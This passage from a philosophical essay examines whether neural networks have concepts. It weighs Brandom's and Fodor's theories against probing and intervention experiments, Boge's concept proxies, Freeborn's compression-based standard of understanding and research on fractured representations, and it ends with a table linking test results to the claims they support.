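Brandom's version also implies that internal tests cannot fully determine which concepts a network has. Forrai discusses Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets make the same inferences about "water", yet they are talking about different liquids. Forrai argues that Brandom can explain this, because under each community's norms the word applies to whatever has the same hidden structure as the local liquid. If that is right, two networks with identical weights could have different concepts because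 different communities use and correct them, and no probe or intervention would detect the difference.

#### Human feedback as a source of norms

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's view to language models. One attraction for them is that it puts the norms of language before mental content, so they can stay neutral about whether models have intentions or consciousness. They look for the norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to a prompt, and a separate reward model learns to score the preferred one higher by minimising

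−E[ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))],

where *r* is the score, *x* the prompt, *y*₁ the preferred response and *y*₂ the other one. If the scores are 2 and 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they are the wrong way round, it is about 1.31. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores.

Training a language model on raters' comparisons resembles a community's sanctions, since people's judgements change what the model does. However, each comparison concerns whole responses to one prompt. Raters can penalise "trout have no gills" because it is false, without holding the model to what follows from its own claim that trout are fish. The model could therefore learn each correct answer as a separate fact. A closer test of commitment would be to show a model two of its own conflicting claims and check whether it withdraws one and revises whatever depended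 on it. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and the way these models process language, and call for more empirical work. An ordinary image classifier is even further from Brandom's standard, because nobody exchanges reasons with it.

### Which inferences count

Jerry Fodor, whose theory inspired the tests on invented classes, rejected inferentialism altogether. In *Having Concepts* (2004), he attacks the view that having a concept consists in being able to sort things correctly, draw certain inferences, or both. He starts one of his three arguments by asking which inferences someone must accept to have the concept "tree". The answer seems to be either all or only some.

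Holism is the view that every inference someone draws with a concept helps determine which concept it is. If this is right, no two people share a concept, because almost everyone has some unusual belief about, say, trees. One person would not keep the same concept from one day to the next, and two people could never disagree about trees because they would be talking about different things. A single training step changes some of a network's inferences, so it would also replace every concept involved. Experiments on knowledge editing would be hard to describe too. After an edit that changes trout from fish to bird, the model would have a new concept with an old name rather than a false belief about trout.

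If only some inferences count, we need a principle for selecting them. The traditional principle is that some inferences hold because of meaning, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried", and others because of how the world is. Fodor replies that nobody has explained what makes an inference hold because of meaning. He sees no reason to think that "unmarried" is literally part of the concept "bachelor". Convention doesn't seem to explain it either, since nobody stipulated the rule, and "copper is a metal" is true at least partly because of what copper is.

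Forrai illustrates the problem with Romeo, who infers from "bachelor" to "happy", and Juliet, who infers "miserable". One reply is that they share a core of inferences supported by their community's norms, such as those to "male" and "unmarried". Brandom considers this compatible with his theory because the core can be open to revision. But he prefers to give up the idea that communication requires identical contents. On his view, Juliet understands Romeo through what he calls scorekeeping, in which she works out what Romeo's claim commits him to given his beliefs, and what it would commit her to given hers.

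A researcher who draws up a list of links for "penguin" is choosing a core. This can be reasonable even if the links aren't true by meaning alone, as long as the researcher says what they are for. A biologist may care whether a network links penguins to vertebrates, while a toy shop's search engine can do without that link. Choosing links for a stated purpose gives the results a definite meaning, though it doesn't answer Fodor's question about what a concept is. Fodor also denies that similarity between concepts can replace identity, but a researcher can report that two networks agree on 90 of 100 links without deciding whether they have the same concept.

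None of the experiments above included a test of scorekeeping. A tester could tell a model that Ana believes penguins are fish, that Ben believes they are mammals, and that both have just learned that Pip is a penguin. Ana is then committed to Pip's being a fish, and Ben to Pip's being a mammal. A model that could keep score would correctly report what each is committed to and still answer "bird" when asked what Pip really is.

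### Recognising, combining and having a reason

Fodor argues that thinking can't consist in recognising, because of how concepts combine (the argument from compositionality). Nobody can recognise every dog, since some died long ago and others might look exactly like cats, so a sorting requirement can only demand that people recognise good examples in favourable conditions. But good examples and favourable conditions don't combine in the way concepts do. Fodor's invented example is a night-flying bluebird, which people might recognise best by a song it sings after dark. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight, and things that fly at night have to be spotted at night. Someone could be good at recognising both and still be unable to recognise the bird, even though anyone who can think "blue", "bird" and "flies at night" can think of a night-flying bluebird.

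This argument works well against sorting but less well against inference. A night-flying bluebird is blue, is a bird and flies at night whatever the light, so at least the strict inferences combine. Fodor would answer that inference needs favourable conditions too, because someone who fails to follow an argument with a 500,000-word premise may still have all the concepts in it. But that limit seems to come from memory and attention, and it affects tests of any ability. A network that succeeds on "striped" and on "car" may still fail on striped cars, so researchers need to test combinations directly.

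Fodor's remaining argument is that both requirements are circular. Someone might sort dogs from other animals by whether they bark. We could find this out by showing them a silent dog, or something that barks but isn't a dog. But even testing every possible case may not be enough. Every triangle is a closed three-sided figure, and every closed three-sided figure is a triangle, so a person who sorts by counting angles will always agree with one who sorts by counting sides. Fodor concludes that sorting shows someone has the concept "triangle" only if they use that concept to sort, which means they must already have it.

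Inference raises the same difficulty. In Fodor's example, a person might infer "John swims" from "John and Mary swim" by reflex, or because of a rare disease. The inference shows a grasp of "and" only if the person draws it because they understand the premise. Understanding would then come before inference and could not consist of it. Fodor instead proposes that having the concept "dog" is simply being able to think about dogs as such.

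Inferentialists reject the claim that understanding comes before use. They think someone learns what "and" means by learning to use it. Fodor knows this and does not claim to have proved his own account. His account also gives little guidance on how to tell whether a network is thinking about dogs.

Even if his arguments succeed, they concern what a concept consists of, and a test needs only evidence that one is present. Some of what he says supports the tests. He accepts that what someone would do with silent dogs bears on which concept they are using, and researchers examine this with reversed cases. He also suggests that sorting by a criterion involves a representation of it playing the right kind of causal role, and researchers examine this with interventions. Interventions might even help with triangles, where no picture could separate angles from sides. If a network represents the two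 separately, a researcher could change one at a time and see which affects the label.

### Substitutes that work until the task changes

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes an intermediate position. He defines a concept undemandingly, as a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and combine with others. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine representations in this way. Boge argues that networks instead develop functional concept proxies. A proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in some set, but fails to do so in some task outside it. A slight change to the task can expose a proxy by revealing missing links or links to something meaningless.

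One of his examples is a network that classified simulated particle collisions. Physicists do this partly by calculating the mass of a short-lived particle from what it decays into. To see whether the network relied on this mass too, researchers weighted each collision by the inverse of the number of collisions with a similar mass. If 200 collisions fell in one range of masses and 50 in another, the weights would be 1/200 and 1/50, so both ranges would count equally and mass would no longer help. In one simulated theory, the network then did no better than chance. In another, it fell to chance only after the researchers also removed information about the directions in which electrons and positrons scattered.

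Boge concludes that the network had a proxy for mass. The proxy served the same purpose in this task as the concept does for a physicist, but he thinks it almost certainly had no links to "particle", "scatter" or "decay". The absence of these links is plausible, since the task did not require them, but he infers it from how the network was trained and cites no test of it.

Boge's evidence that the network makes meaningless links is less convincing. In a network that generated pictures, suppressing the units associated with trees removed trees from the pictures, so those units had the right causal role. Other units produced greyish-violet smudges, and he argues that a network that connects beds with smudges can't have the concept of a bed. But the smudges may be a fault in drawing. Someone whose pen leaks when they draw a bed doesn't believe that beds are smudged. The pictures improved when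 researchers suppressed the units responsible, which fits this explanation at least as well as his.

The definition may also be too broad. A person who thinks whales are fish fails some tasks that a biologist would pass. If one such failure is enough to count as having only a proxy, most people have only proxies for most scientific concepts. It seems better to treat the difference between a proxy and a concept as one of degree, and to ask how wide a range of tasks the person or network can pass.

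Boge also doubted that networks trained on a single fixed objective could add new connections to their concepts, though he expected the case for real concepts to grow stronger as systems developed. Some later evidence fits that expectation. In the experiments with invented entities, for example, language models extended groupings learned in training to properties that appeared only in the prompt.

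#### Features that people have no word for

Researchers often compare a network's shortcuts to the behavior of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his trainer. Boge describes the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, in which a network succeeds because it tracks a real feature of the data that people have no concept for.

The neural network SciNet learned to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions, passing the information through three units. One unit came to match the damping constant, another matched the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers could interpret these units because physics already had names for both quantities. If the pendulum had followed an unknown law, they might not have been able to explain what the units represented. A network can therefore fail every probe for a familiar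 concept because it has learned one that isn't on the researcher's list.

### Tiers and degrees of understanding

Instead of asking whether a network has concepts at all, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models:

- Conceptual understanding: the model has an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing or property.
- State-of-the-world understanding: the model links such features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
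- Principled understanding: the model has found a compact procedure that connects many facts, so it no longer has to rely on memorising them.

Their main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it responded most strongly only to inputs about the bridge. When researchers fixed its activation at ten times the usual maximum, the model generated text describing itself as the bridge, with towers and cables. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary levels. Researchers could test that by suppressing the feature while the model answers normal questions about the bridge.

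An inferentialist would object that the tier of conceptual understanding requires too little. A feature that responded to every picture and name of a trout could qualify even if nothing connected it to "fish". It is also unclear which tier would cover that connection, because state-of-the-world understanding concerns contingent facts, and the fact that trout are fish is hardly contingent.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that models keep cruder mechanisms alongside better ones. A model may have a procedure that works in general and still answer a particular question with a heuristic. For example, the model that could infer Austin from Dallas by way of Texas also had a direct connection between the two cities. A correct answer to one question is therefore little evidence about which mechanism the model will use to answer the next.

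#### A standard based on models

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes a standard that applies to both people and machines. A system has systematic understanding of some property of a target if it meets four conditions. Part of the system must work as an adequate model of the target. The model must track the property without memorising it. Stable "bridge principles" must connect the parts of the model to the target, as when each possible output stands for one number. The system must also be able to use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

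To distinguish a model from memorised data, Freeborn compares the lengths of descriptions. A hypothesis *H* compresses the data *D* if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, *L*(*D* | *H*) the number needed to describe what it leaves unexplained, and *L*(*D*) the number needed to list the data outright. In one of his examples, a small transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. There are 113², or 12,769, pairs. A list of the answers takes about 6.8 bits for each pair, or roughly 87,000 bits in total, while the rule fits in a sentence.

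Freeborn trained the transformer on 60% of the pairs. It soon answered those almost perfectly but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest rose sharply to nearly 100%. Its scores then followed a simple repeating pattern, as they should if they depend only on the sum. Compression is not sufficient, because the feeder shortcut also compresses the training labels, and Freeborn counts shortcuts as the wrong kind of compression.

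Whether this small network understands addition with remainders depends on the standard applied, even if everyone agrees on what it computes. It does understand by Freeborn's standard, and Beckmann and Queloz would probably place it in their highest tier. Boge could call its procedure a proxy, since nothing suggests that the procedure is linked to counting or quantity. On Brandom's account the network has no commitments, and Fodor would want to know whether it can think about numbers.

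Freeborn's conclusions are also limited to the property tested. He credits a transformer trained on Othello moves with understanding the state of the board. Probes could recover about 98% of the squares, and changing the represented board altered the predicted moves correctly, even for boards that can't occur in a game. Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, found that their Othello transformer did not consistently use the board when it learned new labels. Both results could hold for the same network if it used the board to choose legal moves but not for other tasks.

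### Networks that draw the same picture differently

Freeborn expects that most networks won't form a unified model. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that they typically combine many rules, each reliable for some inputs. Large networks can fit their data this way, and training makes small local improvements, with little pressure to reorganise once the error is low. He adds that much human understanding is probably piecemeal too.

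*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) explores a closely related idea by comparing networks that produce the same output. Some came from Picbreeder, a project in which people evolved pictures by repeatedly selecting among the outputs of small neural networks. Others learned to produce the same pictures through gradient descent, the usual training method. According to the blog Emerging Scholars (2025), the evolved network for a face seemed to have separate parts for the eyes and mouth and to represent symmetry, and the one for a butterfly seemed to represent wings and a body. The networks trained by gradient descent seemed to build each picture from a complicated series of partial images without such parts.

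Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured if it splits up information that belongs together, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. Suppose one network stores an eye width *e* = 2 and a mouth width *m* = 3, and draws the left eye, right eye and mouth with widths (*e*, *e*, *m*). Another stores *p* = 2, *q* = 2 and *r* = 1, and draws (*p*, *q*, *p* + *r*). Both draw (2, 2, 3). Raising *e* by 1 gives (3, 3, 3), a face with wider eyes. Raising *p* by 1 gives (3, 2, 4), so the eyes no longer match and the mouth has changed too.

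*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently to interventions. For example, a network that classifies birds could store what follows from "bird" separately for sparrows and penguins, so that changing it for one leaves the other as it was.

Experiments without human users provide some further evidence. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* describes a replication of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the pictures. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, which used a similar set-up, reports that a skull evolved by the models changed smoothly when the researchers disturbed the network's representation. It was less fractured than a skull the researchers had produced directly by gradient descent. This suggests that the effect does not require people to select the pictures,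 though the comparison concerns a single picture.

These results may not apply well to other networks. Each network here has to draw only one picture, so it gains nothing from a representation of eyes that would work for other faces. A model trained on millions of examples benefits more from reusing its parts. The evolved and trained networks also differ in more than the training method, because people arrived at the evolved pictures through a series of earlier ones, whereas gradient descent trained the other networks on the finished picture from the start.

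There are also counterexamples. Freeborn's transformer learned a unified rule for addition through gradient descent, although he notes that this depended on a penalty for large weights and on the existence of a simple rule. In large language models, a single swap of one country for another could change several answers together, which would be hard to explain if the model stored everything about each country in separate fragments. But such swaps often failed, so large models may well be unified in some respects and fractured in others. Kumar and colleagues present their claim as a hypothesis, and so far the evidence for it comes mainly from small networks that each draw a single picture.

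### The strongest claim for each pattern of results

Researchers can usually agree on the middle column of this table even if they disagree about what a concept is. Each row assumes that the test included suitable controls.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The network labels new pictures correctly, but nobody has tested its links. | It separates the category from others in data like the test data. | It may rely on a shortcut. |
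| It defines a concept correctly but often fails to apply it. | It can state the concept but does not use it reliably. | The failures may come from a missing link or from errors in carrying out the task. |
| It answers correctly about related concepts, including atypical members and similar non-members. | It can apply those links when asked. | It may have stored each answer as a separate fact. |
| A probe finds a related concept, but changing that concept has no effect on the output. | The activations contain the information. | The network may use it in another task, or the intervention may have missed part of it. |
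| Related concepts lie close together, or specific ones appear nested under general ones. | The network has learned a structure that partly matches their meanings. | The structure may reflect appearance or co-occurrence, and the network may not use it to infer anything. |
| Changing a part or property changes the label as expected. | The label depends on that property in the cases tested. | The network may not represent why the property matters. |
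| A new property spreads to atypical members but not to similar non-members. | The network uses membership, and not only similarity, to extend what it learns. | It may treat every kind of property alike. |
| Changing the category changes many of its consequences and leaves unrelated facts alone. | The network uses the category as a shared step in reaching those conclusions. | Followers of Brandom would still ask for commitments and reasons. |
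| Several kinds of intervention change most consequences but never a particular one. | That link is probably missing or inactive in the conditions tested. | Whether the network lacks the concept depends on whether the link is essential to it. |
| Two networks give the same outputs but respond differently to the same kind of intervention. | They produce those outputs by different internal means. | The less orderly network may still count as understanding, as people with piecemeal knowledge do. |
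| The network passes all the tests of links, combinations and interventions. | It has something that does the work of the concept across the tasks tested. | It may be a concept or a proxy that would fail in some other task. |
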